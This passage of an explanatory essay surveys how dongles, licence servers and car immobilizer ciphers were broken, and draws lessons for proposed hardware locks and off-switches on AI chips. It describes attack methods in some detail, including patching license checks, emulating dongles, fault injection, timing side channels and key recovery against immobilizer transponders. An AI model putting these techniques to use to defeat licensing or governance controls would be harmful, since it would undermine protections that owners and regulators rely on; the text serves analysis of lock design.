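# How dongles, car immobilizers, printer cartridge chips and console locks were defeated, and what this implies for locking AI chips

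## What does it mean to lock a device with a separate security part?

A security part is a component that must be present or give approval before a device or program will work. That device or program is called the host. Manufacturers have sold such pairs for about forty years. A dongle is a small unit that must be plugged in before an expensive program will start. A car immobilizer keeps the engine off until a chip in the key sends the right code. Many printers will not print from a cartridge that lacks the maker's chip, and game consoles run only software their maker has approved.

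These locks are hard to build because the opponent is the owner of the device. Someone else (the maker, a lender, a government) wants the device to run only on certain conditions, while the owner wants it to run freely. Most computer security protects a machine's owner against strangers, who usually attack over a network. The owner of a locked device, by contrast, can open it and work on it in private, with no deadline, and can buy more if some are ruined. Ross Anderson (2020) writes in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, that if a computer cannot resist physical tampering, "an attacker can simply change the software".

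The same problem has now come up for AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. A government can control the sale of these chips, but a smuggled chip computes as well as any other. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed having the hardware enforce conditions on its use. Every high-performance data-centre chip would carry a hardened security module, which would check that the chip's software is valid and current. Where the rules require it, the module would also check for an operating licence, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and would block the chip if the licence was not renewed. CNAS compared this to the product licences that unlock commercial software. It intended the system for export controls first and international agreements later. It warned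 that commercial versions of the technology are not usually built to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes a more ambitious design called flexHEG. Each AI chip and its memory would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world. That processor could encrypt the chip's traffic, sign statements about its use (for instance, that training a model took less than some amount of computation) or enforce rules. For example, it might require a software update every three months and block the chip if none came. Cutting into the enclosure would trigger erasure of the secret keys. In the earlier *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024),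 a break-in would also permanently destroy the AI chip, which the 2025 design makes optional.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts off-switches embedded in hardware under "requires R&D", his category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Even so, of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, four include kill switches, three include licensing through the chip's built-in software, and two include neither. The US Congress is considering a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require ways of tracking where advanced AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported in November that the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the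 Senate's defence bill.

Forty years of older locks offer some evidence about whether such a lock would hold, but the term "security chip" covers designs that fail in very different ways. For each design, it helps to ask what the security part contributes and where it sits.

### What the part contributes

A hypothetical company sells laser cutters cheaply to workshops, charges a monthly fee, and wants a cutter to stop working if the workshop stops paying. Each cutter has an ordinary controller, a small computer that reads a drawing and drives the motors and the laser. This controller is the host. The company adds a plug-in module as the security part and must decide what the module will do.

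The cheapest arrangement is a presence check. When someone presses start, the controller sends the module a question, compares the reply with the correct one, and fires the laser if they match. The controller doesn't use the reply for the cutting itself. Its software just contains an instruction equivalent to "if the reply is wrong, stop", and an attacker who overwrites that instruction can run the cutter without the module. Spending ten times as much on the module would hardly help, because the same change would still work.

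Suppose instead that the maker encrypts the cutting software and keeps the key in the module. This is key supply. Overwriting one instruction no longer helps an attacker, because the controller can't run the encrypted software without the key. But for a paid-up cutter to work, the key and then the decrypted software must at some point be in the controller's own memory. An attacker who pays for one month and copies that memory may never need the module again.

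One option in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering companion to the flexHEG overview, has this problem. Under this option, breaking the enclosure destroys a key that the AI chip needs to decrypt its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) or its tuning data. Petrie and Aarne concede that a sophisticated adversary would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

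The maker's remaining choice is to have the module do some of the device's work. For example, the controller could send the drawing to the module and get back the motor movements, with the code that converts one into the other kept inside the module. The attacker then has no test to remove and no key worth stealing, and must extract the code or write a replacement. How hard that is depends on the work. If the module only doubled a number, an attacker could figure that out in an afternoon from a list of inputs and outputs. Planning the path of a laser would take a good programmer much longer to replicate, although rival makers of laser cutters have presumably already written something similar.

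A security part's work can be hard to replace because it is secret or because the circuit is hard to reach. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) relies on the second obstacle. It proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks through an AI chip, each doing a simple but necessary job, such as sending data packets left or right according to the first bit of their address. That job is easy to work out, but the circuit that does it is in the middle of the chip, beside the logic that withholds it, and an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging anything around them. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

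Descriptions of a lock often leave its type unclear. For example, "blocking the chip" could mean any of these designs. If the module sends its result to the chip as a yes or no signal on a single wire, the lock is a presence check, however strong the cryptography used to produce that result.

### Where the part sits

Putting a security module in a socket is convenient, but it also lets an attacker unplug the module, study it separately and replace it with an imitation. The attacker can also leave the module in place and insert a small circuit, called an interposer, between it and the controller to read, block or alter the messages that pass between them. Anderson describes how pay-TV pirates used an interposer to discard the messages that would have cancelled a subscriber's channels.

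Soldering the module to the circuit board removes the socket but leaves the wires open to attack. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor's *SoK*, a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, describes how a tiny active component could replace an ordinary resistor on the line between a server's management processor and its memory chip. The component would break the circuit at chosen moments to turn ones into zeros, changing the software on its way to the processor.

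Cryptography can prevent much of this. If two chips encrypt and authenticate their messages, an interposer can't read the messages or change them without being detected. But cryptography can't protect power supplies, reset lines and simple on-off signals, because they can't carry a signature. In the laser cutter, the last link to the laser may well be a plain voltage on a wire, which an attacker can supply.

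When the security part is on the same die (piece of silicon) as the function it controls, no exposed wires run between them. Harrison and colleagues estimate that the features an attacker must manipulate are a hundred to a million times larger on a board than on a chip. Soldering irons and hobbyist test gear are enough to attack a board, while attacking a chip requires microscopic probes or a focused ion beam, a machine that mills and deposits material at the scale of nanometres. Harrison and colleagues recommend designing the board so that an attacker has to attack the chip instead.

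Building the security part into AI chips would take years. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding hardware to all the leading AI chip designs might take one to four years, and cite an estimate that it then takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years before an older generation of chips stops being used for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A part fitted to existing chips could arrive much sooner, but would be easier to separate from the chip it is supposed to control.

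The security part can also be outside the device. If the cutter has to contact the maker's server, the attacker has no module to open. But a server that only grants permission is still performing a presence check, which the attacker can defeat by overwriting the same instruction in the controller. A server that plans the laser's path is a much better lock, but the cutter then stops whenever the connection does. Cloud computing goes further, since the customer never holds the chip. Ansari counts access control by cloud providers among the measures that can be deployed today, but customers can move to a provider under laxer rules, and this control doesn't cover chips on their own premises.

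For the cutter, the combinations come out roughly like this:

| | Discrete part, plugged in or on the board | On-die part | Remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Presence check** | Overwrite the test in the host's software, or imitate the reply | Get altered software to run, disturb the test, or edit the silicon | Overwrite the test, or imitate the server |
| **Key supply** | Copy the key from the wire or from the host's memory | Get the key or the decrypted software out of the chip | Copy the key when it arrives |
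| **Work done in the part** | Extract the work from the part, or rebuild it | Rebuild the work and connect it inside the chip | Rebuild the work |

### Keys, checks and ways around them

If the controller always sent the module the same message, anyone could record the reply and play it back. A challenge-response protocol prevents such replays by having one side send a fresh random number and the other use a secret key to compute a reply that is valid only for that number.

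Petrie's off-switch uses this exchange to deliver licences. Each security block generates a fresh number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner forwards it to whoever authorizes use. The authorizer returns a licence signed for that nonce. The block checks the signature and adds to a usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers up and falls by one with every operation, and the block halts when it runs out. The chip therefore stops unless it keeps receiving licences. It has to work this way because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. An old licence would work again only if a nonce repeated. With 128-bit nonces and about 36 trillion licences already issued, Petrie puts the chance of a match at 36 × 10¹² / 2¹²⁸, or about 10⁻²⁵.

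Guessing the key is impractical at those odds, so attackers try to extract or steal it. The damage they can then do depends on how many devices share the key. Anderson notes that pay-TV cards often contained one universal secret, so anyone who extracted it could make counterfeit cards in quantity. A thief who breaks the chip on a bank card, by contrast, can steal from only one account. With public-key cryptography, the device that checks a signature needs only a public key, so it contains no secret to steal. Petrie's blocks work this way. Anyone who stole the authorizer's private key could still issue unlimited valid licences, so Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using separate keys for separate batches of chips.

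A class break is an attack that, once found, works cheaply on every device of the same kind. If finding the attack costs F and applying it to each device costs v, then unlocking N devices costs F/N + v per device. With invented figures of $10 million for F and $50 for v, unlocking a single device would cost just over $10 million, but unlocking 10,000 would cost $1,050 each, a small fraction of the price of a data-centre AI chip. The larger N is, the less an increase in F adds to the cost per device. Device-unique keys and thousands of separate blocks are both attempts to keep v high.

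The presence check looked hopeless because the attacker could rewrite the controller's software, and secure boot is the standard remedy. When the device starts, a small program in permanent memory checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of software before running it. That piece checks the one after it, and so on. Altered software fails the check. Rollback protection adds a stored version number, so that an attacker cannot load an old, properly signed release with a known vulnerability.

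Attackers often respond with fault injection, also called glitching. They briefly disturb a chip's power, clock or reset line at the right moment to make it commit an error. According to Petrie and Aarne, the attacker usually replaces the firmware, then disturbs the voltage exactly when the chip is checking the signature, so that the check passes when it should fail. Designers make the right moment harder to hit by repeating important checks and putting random delays between them.

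An attacker can also learn a secret through a side channel, which is information that leaks through a device's timing, power use or emissions. If the cutter's controller compares a 16-byte code with the correct one, byte by byte, and stops at the first mismatch, a guess with the right first byte takes slightly longer to fail. By timing the failures, an attacker can work out the code one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries. Blind guessing could take up to 256¹⁶ tries, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

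Designers distinguish three kinds of protection against someone who opens the device. Tamper resistance makes it hard to get in, tamper response erases secrets or disables the device when someone does, and tamper evidence leaves marks for an inspector to find. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying how chips have been used, since an owner could hardly open a large number of them undetected. A guarantee about future use needs tamper response, because without it an owner who no longer minds being discovered can break in and keep using the chips.

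Some locks can also recover after a break through new keys, software or parts in the field, which is called renewability. A pay-TV company could send its subscribers new cards fairly quickly and cheaply. The compulsory updates in flexHEG would similarly fix software flaws, but they could not change the circuits in chips that have already left the factory.

### Who is attacking

We can learn little from how long a lock lasted unless we know who tried to break it. In 1991 IBM launched the 4753 security module, a shielded computer for guarding cryptographic keys. The accompanying white paper sorted attackers into three classes that engineers still cite. Class 1, "clever outsiders", are often very intelligent but may not know the system well. They have moderately sophisticated equipment and tend to exploit an existing weakness instead of creating one. Class 2, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialized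 training, potential access to most of the system, and often very good instruments. Class 3, "funded organizations", can assemble teams of specialists with great resources and the most advanced tools, and may recruit insiders. According to Anderson, a typical microcontroller is designed to stop clever outsiders, the early 4753 to stop knowledgeable insiders, and its successor, the 4758, to stop funded organizations.

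Anderson calls the classification "a bit dated". Class 1 attackers now rent class 3 equipment, such as a focused ion beam for about a hundred dollars an hour. Class 3 now includes commercial competitors and university teams as well as national laboratories. Friendly manufacturers gave Anderson's own university team samples of their rivals' products to break. The attackers considered in the AI proposals start near the top of the scale. Petrie's main adversary is a clandestine project with perhaps a billion dollars. His more ambitious case is a state that attacks the chips openly and may have helped make them, which none of IBM's classes quite describes.

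The classes also apply to whoever finds an attack, and someone else may use it. For example, a funded laboratory can find a class break and sell it to someone with a soldering iron.

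## Why did software dongles so often fail?

Dongles spread after cheap microcomputers created a mass market for software that anyone could copy. In 1976 Bill Gates complained in an open letter that fewer than 10% of microcomputer users had paid Microsoft for its version of the BASIC programming language. Programs on older minicomputers could check the processor's serial number before running. Early microcomputers had no such numbers, so software companies had to attach something unique to each machine. According to *Copyright and DRM*, another chapter of Anderson's textbook, the standard choice was a dongle. The simplest dongles contained a serial number, the most common ran a simple challenge-response protocol, and some top-end ones performed a critical part of the program's computation.

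### The check and the edit

Suppose a company sells engineers a program that works out whether a bridge will stand. With a serial-number dongle, the start of the program looks something like this:

```
serial = read_dongle()
if serial != 48213:
    stop
calculate_bridge()
```

A challenge-response dongle is harder to copy, because its reply changes every time:

```
challenge = random_number()
reply = send_to_dongle(challenge)
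if reply is not valid for challenge:
    stop
calculate_bridge()
```

An attacker who deletes everything before the last line ends up with the same program in both cases:

```
calculate_bridge()
```

As with the laser cutter, the program's calculation did not use the dongle's reply, so a longer key or a better chip in the dongle would not slow down an attacker editing the program.

Buyers receive machine code, which is much harder to read than these few lines, but an attacker can examine it with a debugger, a tool that runs a program step by step and shows what is in memory. The attacker is again the owner of the machine. *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) calls this a "man-at-the-end" attack.

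According to Anderson, many hobbyists removed dongle checks for sport and raced to put unprotected versions online after a product's launch. Even licensed customers sometimes used these versions because they were easier to back up and often more reliable. Others removed the checks for money. In the mid-1980s, a Houston company openly sold KeyCard Eliminator, a $99 tool that removed the hardware check from the network operating system NetWare. A NetWare licence then cost more than a thousand dollars, according to OS/2 Museum's *Unlocking NetWare 2.0a*.

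The cost of unlocking one more copy, v in the earlier formula F/N + v, was close to zero because once one skilled person had found the edit, everyone else could copy the result.

### Imitating the dongle

An attacker can also leave the program unchanged and imitate the dongle, usually with software called an emulator, which intercepts the program's messages and returns the right replies.

The two attacks require different knowledge. To remove the checks, an attacker has to find every place where the program acts on the dongle's reply, and probably has to repeat the work for each new version. The dongle's internal design doesn't matter for this attack. To imitate the dongle, the attacker must know how it would reply. If it only returns a serial number, one recording is enough. If it uses challenge-response, the attacker needs its secret key, unless the programmer took a shortcut such as reusing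 the same few challenges. A program that checks replies by computing them itself must also contain the key, so the attacker can look for it there. A good emulator is worth the extra effort because it can keep working after updates, and it leaves the program's code unchanged, so a program that inspects its own code for tampering will find nothing wrong.

*Software Protection* (Collberg, 2014), a university lecture on cracking and its prevention, reproduces an advertisement from a website that made emulators to order for several leading brands of dongle. The price depended on the type of protection, not on the price of the program. An advertisement is poor evidence that the emulators always worked, but the pricing suggests that the sellers regarded emulating a given type of dongle as the same job whatever program it protected.

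*Defeating a 40-year-old copy protection dongle* (Brant, 2026) describes an attack that falls somewhere between the two attacks above. Dmitry Brant was helping a friend's accounting firm move off software it had used for four decades, which still ran on a Windows 98 computer with a dongle in the parallel port (the socket that printers used). The routine that communicated with the dongle was only 144 bytes long. It sent values to the port, collected the responses, and after a few seconds returned a two-byte number to the rest of the program.

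Brant noticed that the routine that communicated with the dongle took no input, so it had to return the same number every time, however elaborate the exchange was. He overwrote the routine's first four bytes so that it returned a number immediately. He worked out one of the number's two bytes from the code and used a script to try all 256 possible values of the other until the program started. The program still tested the number, but the test now always passed.

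The dongle protected a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler copied its own dongle routine into everything it produced, so once Brant had patched the compiler, it copied the patched routine instead. He wondered whether the compiler's makers had failed to use the dongle properly, which is quite possible, since a dongle maker can't control how its customers write the code that checks for the dongle.

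### Ten minutes with a USB dongle

In *Assessment of Dongle-based Software Copy Protection Combined with Additional Protection Methods* (2011), Liutkevicius, Vrubliauskas and Kazanavicius timed the attack on a newer device, a commercial USB dongle with a unique identification number and 128 bytes of memory. They wrote a small program that stayed locked unless the dongle's number matched one stored in the program. They made versions in three programming languages and broke them with widely available tools.

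They then added two common protections. Obfuscation scrambles a program's names and structure to make it hard to follow. Packing compresses or encrypts the program until it runs. The approximate times, in minutes, were:

| | C++ | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dongle only** | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **With obfuscation** | not tried | 3 and 8 (two tools) | 7 |
| **With packing** | 15 | not broken | not tried |

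Obfuscation did so little because it could rename the program's own functions but not those in the dongle maker's library. The manual that dongle makers give to programmers lists those names, so an attacker can search for them. For the packed C++ version, Liutkevicius and colleagues found an old unpacker online that still worked, though it was written for earlier versions of the packing tool. Their general-purpose tools could not open the packed C# version, but they thought the right tool would have.

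These times are probably too short for a real product. The researchers had written the program themselves, and it did almost nothing except check the dongle. One obfuscated version took less time than the plain one, presumably because they had practiced by then. But Thales, a leading dongle manufacturer, doesn't give a much longer figure. In *License Dongles as Part of a Flexible Software Security Strategy*, it concedes that a simple presence check is easy to break, either by removing the check or by faking the dongle's presence, and that someone who knows how might need just a couple of hours.

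Liutkevicius and colleagues recommended a custom packer, for which no ready-made unpacker would exist. They admitted that this was rather unrealistic, since the protection could cost more than the program. They believed that dongles that run part of the program themselves would be very hard to break, but they hadn't tested any.

### More checks

Some dongle makers advised programmers to call the dongle from many places and at random moments. Collberg also suggests adding bogus calls and disguising the real ones, for example by storing a reply and testing it only later. If an attacker misses one check, the program may seem to work but stop an hour into a job.

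This adds little work for the attacker if all the calls go through the same library, only a few minutes by Liutkevicius and colleagues' estimate. The attacker also doesn't have to understand the disguises. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) found that hackers preferred tampering with a program or its execution to reverse-engineering a protection. They learned only enough to get the result they wanted and left the rest of the protection in place.

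Paying customers run every dongle check every time they use the software. In *Version of Cubase that does not use the dongle*, a thread on the forum of music software company Steinberg, one user complained that versions of its recording program Cubase made so many calls to the dongle that the protection got in the way of legitimate users.

### Encrypted programs

Thales recommends encrypting the program and storing the key on the dongle, so that the program needs the key to run instead of just checking that the dongle is present. *Methods of executable code protection* (2014) points out that an attacker who buys a single licensed copy can still copy the decrypted program from memory. It proposes encrypting many sections separately, encrypting each one again as soon as it has run, and replacing them all in every new version. The attacker then has to collect the program piece by piece and start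 over after each release.

Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) took this approach close to its limit in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. They built 44 protections to test how well AI models can reverse-engineer software, that is, work out what a program does without its source code. Their main design rule was "fold, don't branch". A program that guards against debuggers usually tests for one and stops if it finds it, and an attacker can delete that test. Their programs instead used the result of the debugger check to calculate the decryption key. This left no yes-or-no test to delete, because an attached debugger produced the wrong key and the code decrypted to garbage.

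Each small block of the program had its own key. Some versions decrypted a block only when the processor reached it, and others fetched a key from a licence server for every run. But Spence and colleagues accept that no scheme running on the attacker's machine can hide code that the processor must execute, and that a key from a server has to be in memory during an authorized run.

The protections still greatly lowered most of the AI models' scores. On programs built the same way with and without the protections, the average score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.33 out of 6 to 0.32, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.69 to 2.50. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points, though its cost per point was one and a half times as high with the protections. In a separate run without safeguards or spending limits, Astra fully succeeded in 83% to 91% of attempts on each of the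 eight protected configurations, compared with 89% on unprotected programs. Keeping the key on a server made no clear difference.

The tasks were jobs such as reconstructing a secret file format rather than removing a licence check, so they did not test dongles directly. But wrappers protect a program mainly by making it tedious to understand, and anyone with access to such a model can now do that work with little effort.

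### Code inside the dongle

The remaining option is Anderson's top grade, in which the bridge program would look more like this:

```
forces = dongle_calculate(bridge)
draw(forces)
```

If an attacker deletes the first line, the program has nothing to draw. Anderson thinks a lasting scheme has to work this way. Unless a vendor keeps critical code where it can't be copied, he writes, "kids with debuggers will always break your scheme eventually".

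The vendor still has to choose the right code to move into the dongle. *Resilient Self-Debugging Software Protection* (2020) discusses a related defence that moves fragments of a program into a second process on the same computer. Professional testers in a European research project looked for ways to reach their goal that used few or none of the moved fragments. A vendor who puts a rarely used export function in the dongle would have the same problem. The vendor should choose a function that nobody can do without, but then a small, slow device has to perform it constantly. *Avoid Dongle Disasters* (Walker, 2008), an article in the recording magazine Sound on Sound, mentions that some music programs became more responsive when users moved their licences to a newer model of dongle.

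That dongle, from the German company Syncrosoft, is the best-known candidate for a lock of this kind that lasted. According to *A short introduction to Syncrosoft* on hopeinenomena.fi, part of the application's code is encrypted on the key, and the program contacts the key from time to time to keep working. Steinberg used the system for Cubase and later bought Syncrosoft, as Sweetwater's *Steinberg Acquires Syncrosoft* reported.

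It is hard to establish how long Cubase's dongle resisted cracking. In the Steinberg forum discussion, one user insisted that outsiders had never compromised the company's programs, and others disagreed. A poster in *Licensing your own software*, a thread on a programmers' forum, wrote that emulators could by then copy the code a dongle runs and imitate its processor, and gave Cubase as an example. People who use or crack music software are not neutral witnesses, and these posts do not provide a dated record of an attack. The claim that code in the dongle kept Cubase safe for years may be true, but it rests largely on reputation.

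The evidence on iLok, the most widely used dongle in music software, is a little less favorable. Its maker, PACE Anti-Piracy, acknowledges potential weaknesses in the protocol between a dongle and the program in *how to protect your software*. The same Steinberg user who thought Cubase was safe said that crackers had readily broken iLok protection. In another forum thread, *Thoughts on Ilok?*, a user quotes the cracking group R2R boasting that its version of a PACE-protected plug-in was better than the original because it had fixed an audible fault. PACE's vice president, Andrew Kirk, who has a commercial interest in promoting iLok, told MusicRadar in *What's the future of music software copy protection?* that it gave publishers the highest level of protection, and that the challenge-response systems some of them had developed themselves were easy to crack.

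Walker found in 2008 that Magix used CodeMeter, a more sophisticated dongle from Wibu-Systems, for two audio programs, but that few other audio developers had adopted it. Its limited use makes its strength hard to judge, because a lock on a few specialist products attracts fewer attackers than one on Cubase.

### What dongles cost paying customers

Dongles add to the price of every copy, they get lost, and those with batteries eventually run down. By 2014, according to Collberg, vendors used them only for very expensive programs.

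Dongles caused paying customers problems that users of cracked copies didn't have. A customer who lost a dongle could lose everything it unlocked. Walker reports that Steinberg and the plug-in maker Waves required theft victims to buy their software again, and that ordinary household insurance would usually pay for the plastic key but not for the licences on it. PACE sold cover against downtime for $30 a year per iLok, but Waves was among the companies that didn't take part. One reader had two iLoks fail within six weeks and lost the use of his Waves plug-ins for about five days each time. In *To Protect And Serve?*, Langford (2009) describes flying to his second workplace with his dongle, plugging it in, and getting a "protection error".

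Mass-market vendors had mostly given up on dongles long before. Anderson lists several reasons besides cracking. Dongles interfered with one another, and copy protection made backups difficult. Casual users would sooner abandon a program than pay for it, while some people who liked a pirated copy later bought a real one. Software prices also fell. In 1983, when a typical compiler cost about $500, Borland released Turbo Pascal at $49.95 and did very well. The games business moved instead to closed consoles that run only signed code.

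### Servers, lawsuits and subscriptions

Makers of expensive business software, such as programs for designing chips and ships, moved to licence servers, which appeared in 1988. A licence server is a machine on the customer's network that acts as a dongle for all the others. It can enforce terms that a single dongle can't, such as letting any 20 of a company's computers run a program at once.

The lock was still a presence check, which Anderson says attackers could defeat by disassembling the program, although this got harder as programs grew. The risk of being caught changed more than the lock did. From 1988, Microsoft and its trade organizations brought prosecutions against large companies that tolerated unlicensed copies, and after a few such cases the practice lost its appeal. IBM had already decided in 1969 to rely on the law, because technical locks would burden customers without stopping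 clever thieves. Security updates also helped, because once Microsoft began issuing them monthly in 2003, no sensible company wanted to run software it couldn't update.

Both pressures work on a business that can be sued and has a reputation to protect, but they would have much less effect on an attacker whom no court can reach and who is content to keep running an old version.

The law also restricted the vendors. A lock that regularly needs new codes gives whoever issues them a great deal of power. In 1993 a software company director in Scunthorpe, England, used such a lock in a dispute over an invoice. His customers' software froze unless they regularly entered new codes, and he withheld the codes. The court convicted him under the Computer Misuse Act.

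Steinberg gave up its dongle in 2022. Ben Timms, who led the project, told KVR Audio in *Steinberg's new licensing system* (2022) that musicians now work on laptops and often travel, that making and shipping dongles was wasteful, and that the old system's technical foundation was "creaking at the seams" during product launches. MusicTech's *Steinberg is killing its dongle, but why?* noted that customers who bought Cubase online also had to wait for a dongle to arrive by post. The new system lets a customer activate the program on up to three computers. According to the company's *Announcement concerning the future of license management for Steinberg products*, the program periodically contacts a licence server, which is a remote presence check, unless the customer chooses offline activation. Timms said Steinberg had accepted less emphasis on preventing piracy in return for better service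 to paying customers.

PACE has moved in the same direction but kept its dongle, the iLok. Since January 2018, users of Pro Tools, a leading recording program, have been able to run it without the physical iLok by connecting to PACE's servers. But in a survey by the plug-in maker Nugen Audio, cited by Sound on Sound, 46% of respondents preferred iLok to the alternatives.

Dongle systems that depend on a server can fail in other ways. When PACE moved iLok to a new system in 2013, some customers' licences stopped validating. PACE said fewer than 1% of active users had serious problems, but Attack Magazine's *ilok license manager software update deletes users plugin licences* reported studios out of action for over a week. Old systems are also awkward to shut down. In *Steinberg License System Change*, Timms was still looking for ways to let people use their older software after the dongle servers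 closed. Steinberg later set the shutdown for 20 May 2025, according to Sound on Sound's *Steinberg eLicenser support to end in May*.

Software as a service, in which the program runs on the vendor's computers and the customer uses it over the internet, is a much stronger lock than online activation. It works on the same principle as the top-grade dongle, but with a data centre in place of a small chip on a slow connection. The customer never receives the part of the program that runs on the server, so cannot edit it. In 2008 Anderson suggested that this "may be the ultimate copyright protection", and the industry has been moving towards it since the early 2010s. Customers can still share a password, but to run the program without the vendor they would have to steal the code from the vendor's machines or write it again themselves.

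## How were car immobilizers defeated, and did they still prevent theft?

A car immobilizer is a presence check, like most dongles, but its usual attacker is a thief rather than the owner. The thief has a few minutes in a street or car park and steals one car, whereas an owner would have unlimited time in private.

Before immobilizers, many thieves hot-wired cars, starting the engine without a key by connecting the ignition wires. The European Union has required an immobilizer in every new passenger car since October 1998, Australia since 2001 and Canada since 2007. The US has no such law, but *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) cites an estimate that 86% of new cars sold there had one. By 2015, researchers had broken all four of the most widely used immobilizer chips. Over the same decades, car theft fell by more than half in several rich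 countries.

### From the key to the engine

The security part is a transponder, a small radio chip in the plastic head of the car key. The chip has no battery, so when the driver turns the key, an antenna coil around the ignition lock powers it and sends it a challenge. The chip uses a secret key to compute its reply. The remote control that opens the doors is usually a separate system.

It would be natural to assume that the transponder communicates with the computer that runs the engine. Bokslag (2019), in *Vehicle immobilization revisited*, examined a Peugeot, a Fiat and an Opel and found another computer in between. The transponder authenticated itself to the body computer, and the body computer then authenticated itself to the engine computer in a second exchange, over the car's internal network:

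```
transponder  --radio-->  body computer  --data bus-->  engine computer
```

The engine won't start until both exchanges succeed.

This gives a thief several places to attack. He can work out the transponder's secret key and imitate it, or forward its radio signal from wherever the owner is. He can get the body computer to accept a new car key. He can also imitate the body computer, or reprogram the engine computer. Giving the transponder a better cipher makes it harder to imitate but doesn't prevent the other attacks.

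### Four ciphers

A secret key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. That only holds if the cipher has no shortcuts and the manufacturer picks keys at random. The best-known attacks on immobilizer ciphers looked like this:

| Transponder | Secret key | Possibilities left to try | Time and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DST40** (2005) | 40 bits | 2⁴⁰ | About 10 hours on one $200 board |
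| **Hitag2** (2012) | 48 bits | 2³⁵ | 6 minutes with a laptop and a $200 radio board |
| **Megamos Crypto** (2015) | 96 bits | 2⁵⁶, or about 200,000 if the chip's memory was unlocked | 2 days on a machine with 120 configurable chips, or 30 minutes with a radio board |
| **DST80** (2020) | 80 bits | 2⁴¹ for a Tesla, 2²⁴ for Kia and Hyundai, 1 for Toyota | Seconds or less |

DST40 is the simplest case, because the attack just tried every key. Texas Instruments introduced the chip in 1995 and kept its cipher secret. In *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device* (2005), Bono, Green and colleagues started with a rough diagram from a company presentation that was wrong in places. They loaded chips with keys they chose, sent carefully selected challenges, and worked out the rest of the cipher from the replies, without having to open a chip.

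Finding a real car's secret key required two challenge-reply pairs. The key is 40 bits long and the reply only 24, so about 2⁴⁰ / 2²⁴ = 65,536 keys would give the right reply to any one challenge. The second pair almost always eliminates all but the correct key. A transponder answers up to eight challenges a second, so someone standing next to the owner could collect both pairs in a quarter of a second.

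The search ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure. Bono and colleagues fitted 32 copies of the cipher onto one. Each copy took 200 clock cycles to test a key, and the clock ran at 100 million cycles per second:

32 × 100,000,000 / 200 = 16 million keys per second

There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, so trying them all takes about 19 hours, or a little longer in practice. On average the right key turns up halfway through, and in *Exploiting RFIDs*, a plainer account of the same work, Bono and colleagues put the expected time at just over 10 hours. Sixteen boards, costing less than $3,500 in total, cut this to about 40 minutes. When Texas Instruments sent five chips as a test, the team recovered all five keys in under two hours. They also started their own 2005 Ford Escape using a bare metal key and a computer that imitated the transponder.

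If the chip had used a sound 80-bit key, each of the 1.1 trillion possible values for the first 40 bits would have required its own 10-hour search for the other 40, or about 1.25 billion years in total on one board. A million boards would have cost $200 million and still taken more than a thousand years. Hardware has become much faster since 2005, but the attack would still cost far more than anyone would spend to steal a Ford.

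The industry moved to longer keys, though sometimes only slightly longer. Hitag2, which Philips (later NXP) introduced in 1996, had 48-bit keys. If the sixteen boards could test Hitag2 keys as fast as DST40 keys, the search would take 256 times as long, or about a week. The chip was in more than 200 car models, and NXP advertised its security as unbreakable.

Others had reverse-engineered the cipher in 2007. In *Gone in 360 Seconds*, Verdult, Garcia and Balasch found a way to avoid searching all 48 bits of the secret key at once. In one of every four attempts to start the car, on average, a bit that the car transmitted depended on only the first 34 bits of the cipher's internal state. This let them test a guess at 34 bits of the key without knowing the other 14. They had the car make 136 attempts, which took about a minute. About a quarter of these, or 34, gave useful tests, which was enough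 to eliminate nearly all the wrong guesses. A laptop did the remaining computation in less than five minutes.

A thief would still have needed to get close to the owner first. The cars challenged only transponders whose identification numbers they recognized, so the thief had to read a valid number from the owner's transponder by radio. Most cars also required a password from the transponder, but at least half of those tested used a default or predictable one.

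Verdult and colleagues tried their attacks on more than 20 cars and found other mistakes by the carmakers. Most of the cars from one French manufacturer had transponders whose secret key could be obtained without breaking the cipher. Another French car was supposed to generate random 32-bit numbers for its challenges, but 24 of the bits were always zero, leaving only 256 possibilities. NXP had been encouraging carmakers for years to switch to chips with AES, a public and well-studied cipher. Those chips cost at most a dollar more, and some of the affected cars sold for over $50,000.

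### The injunction

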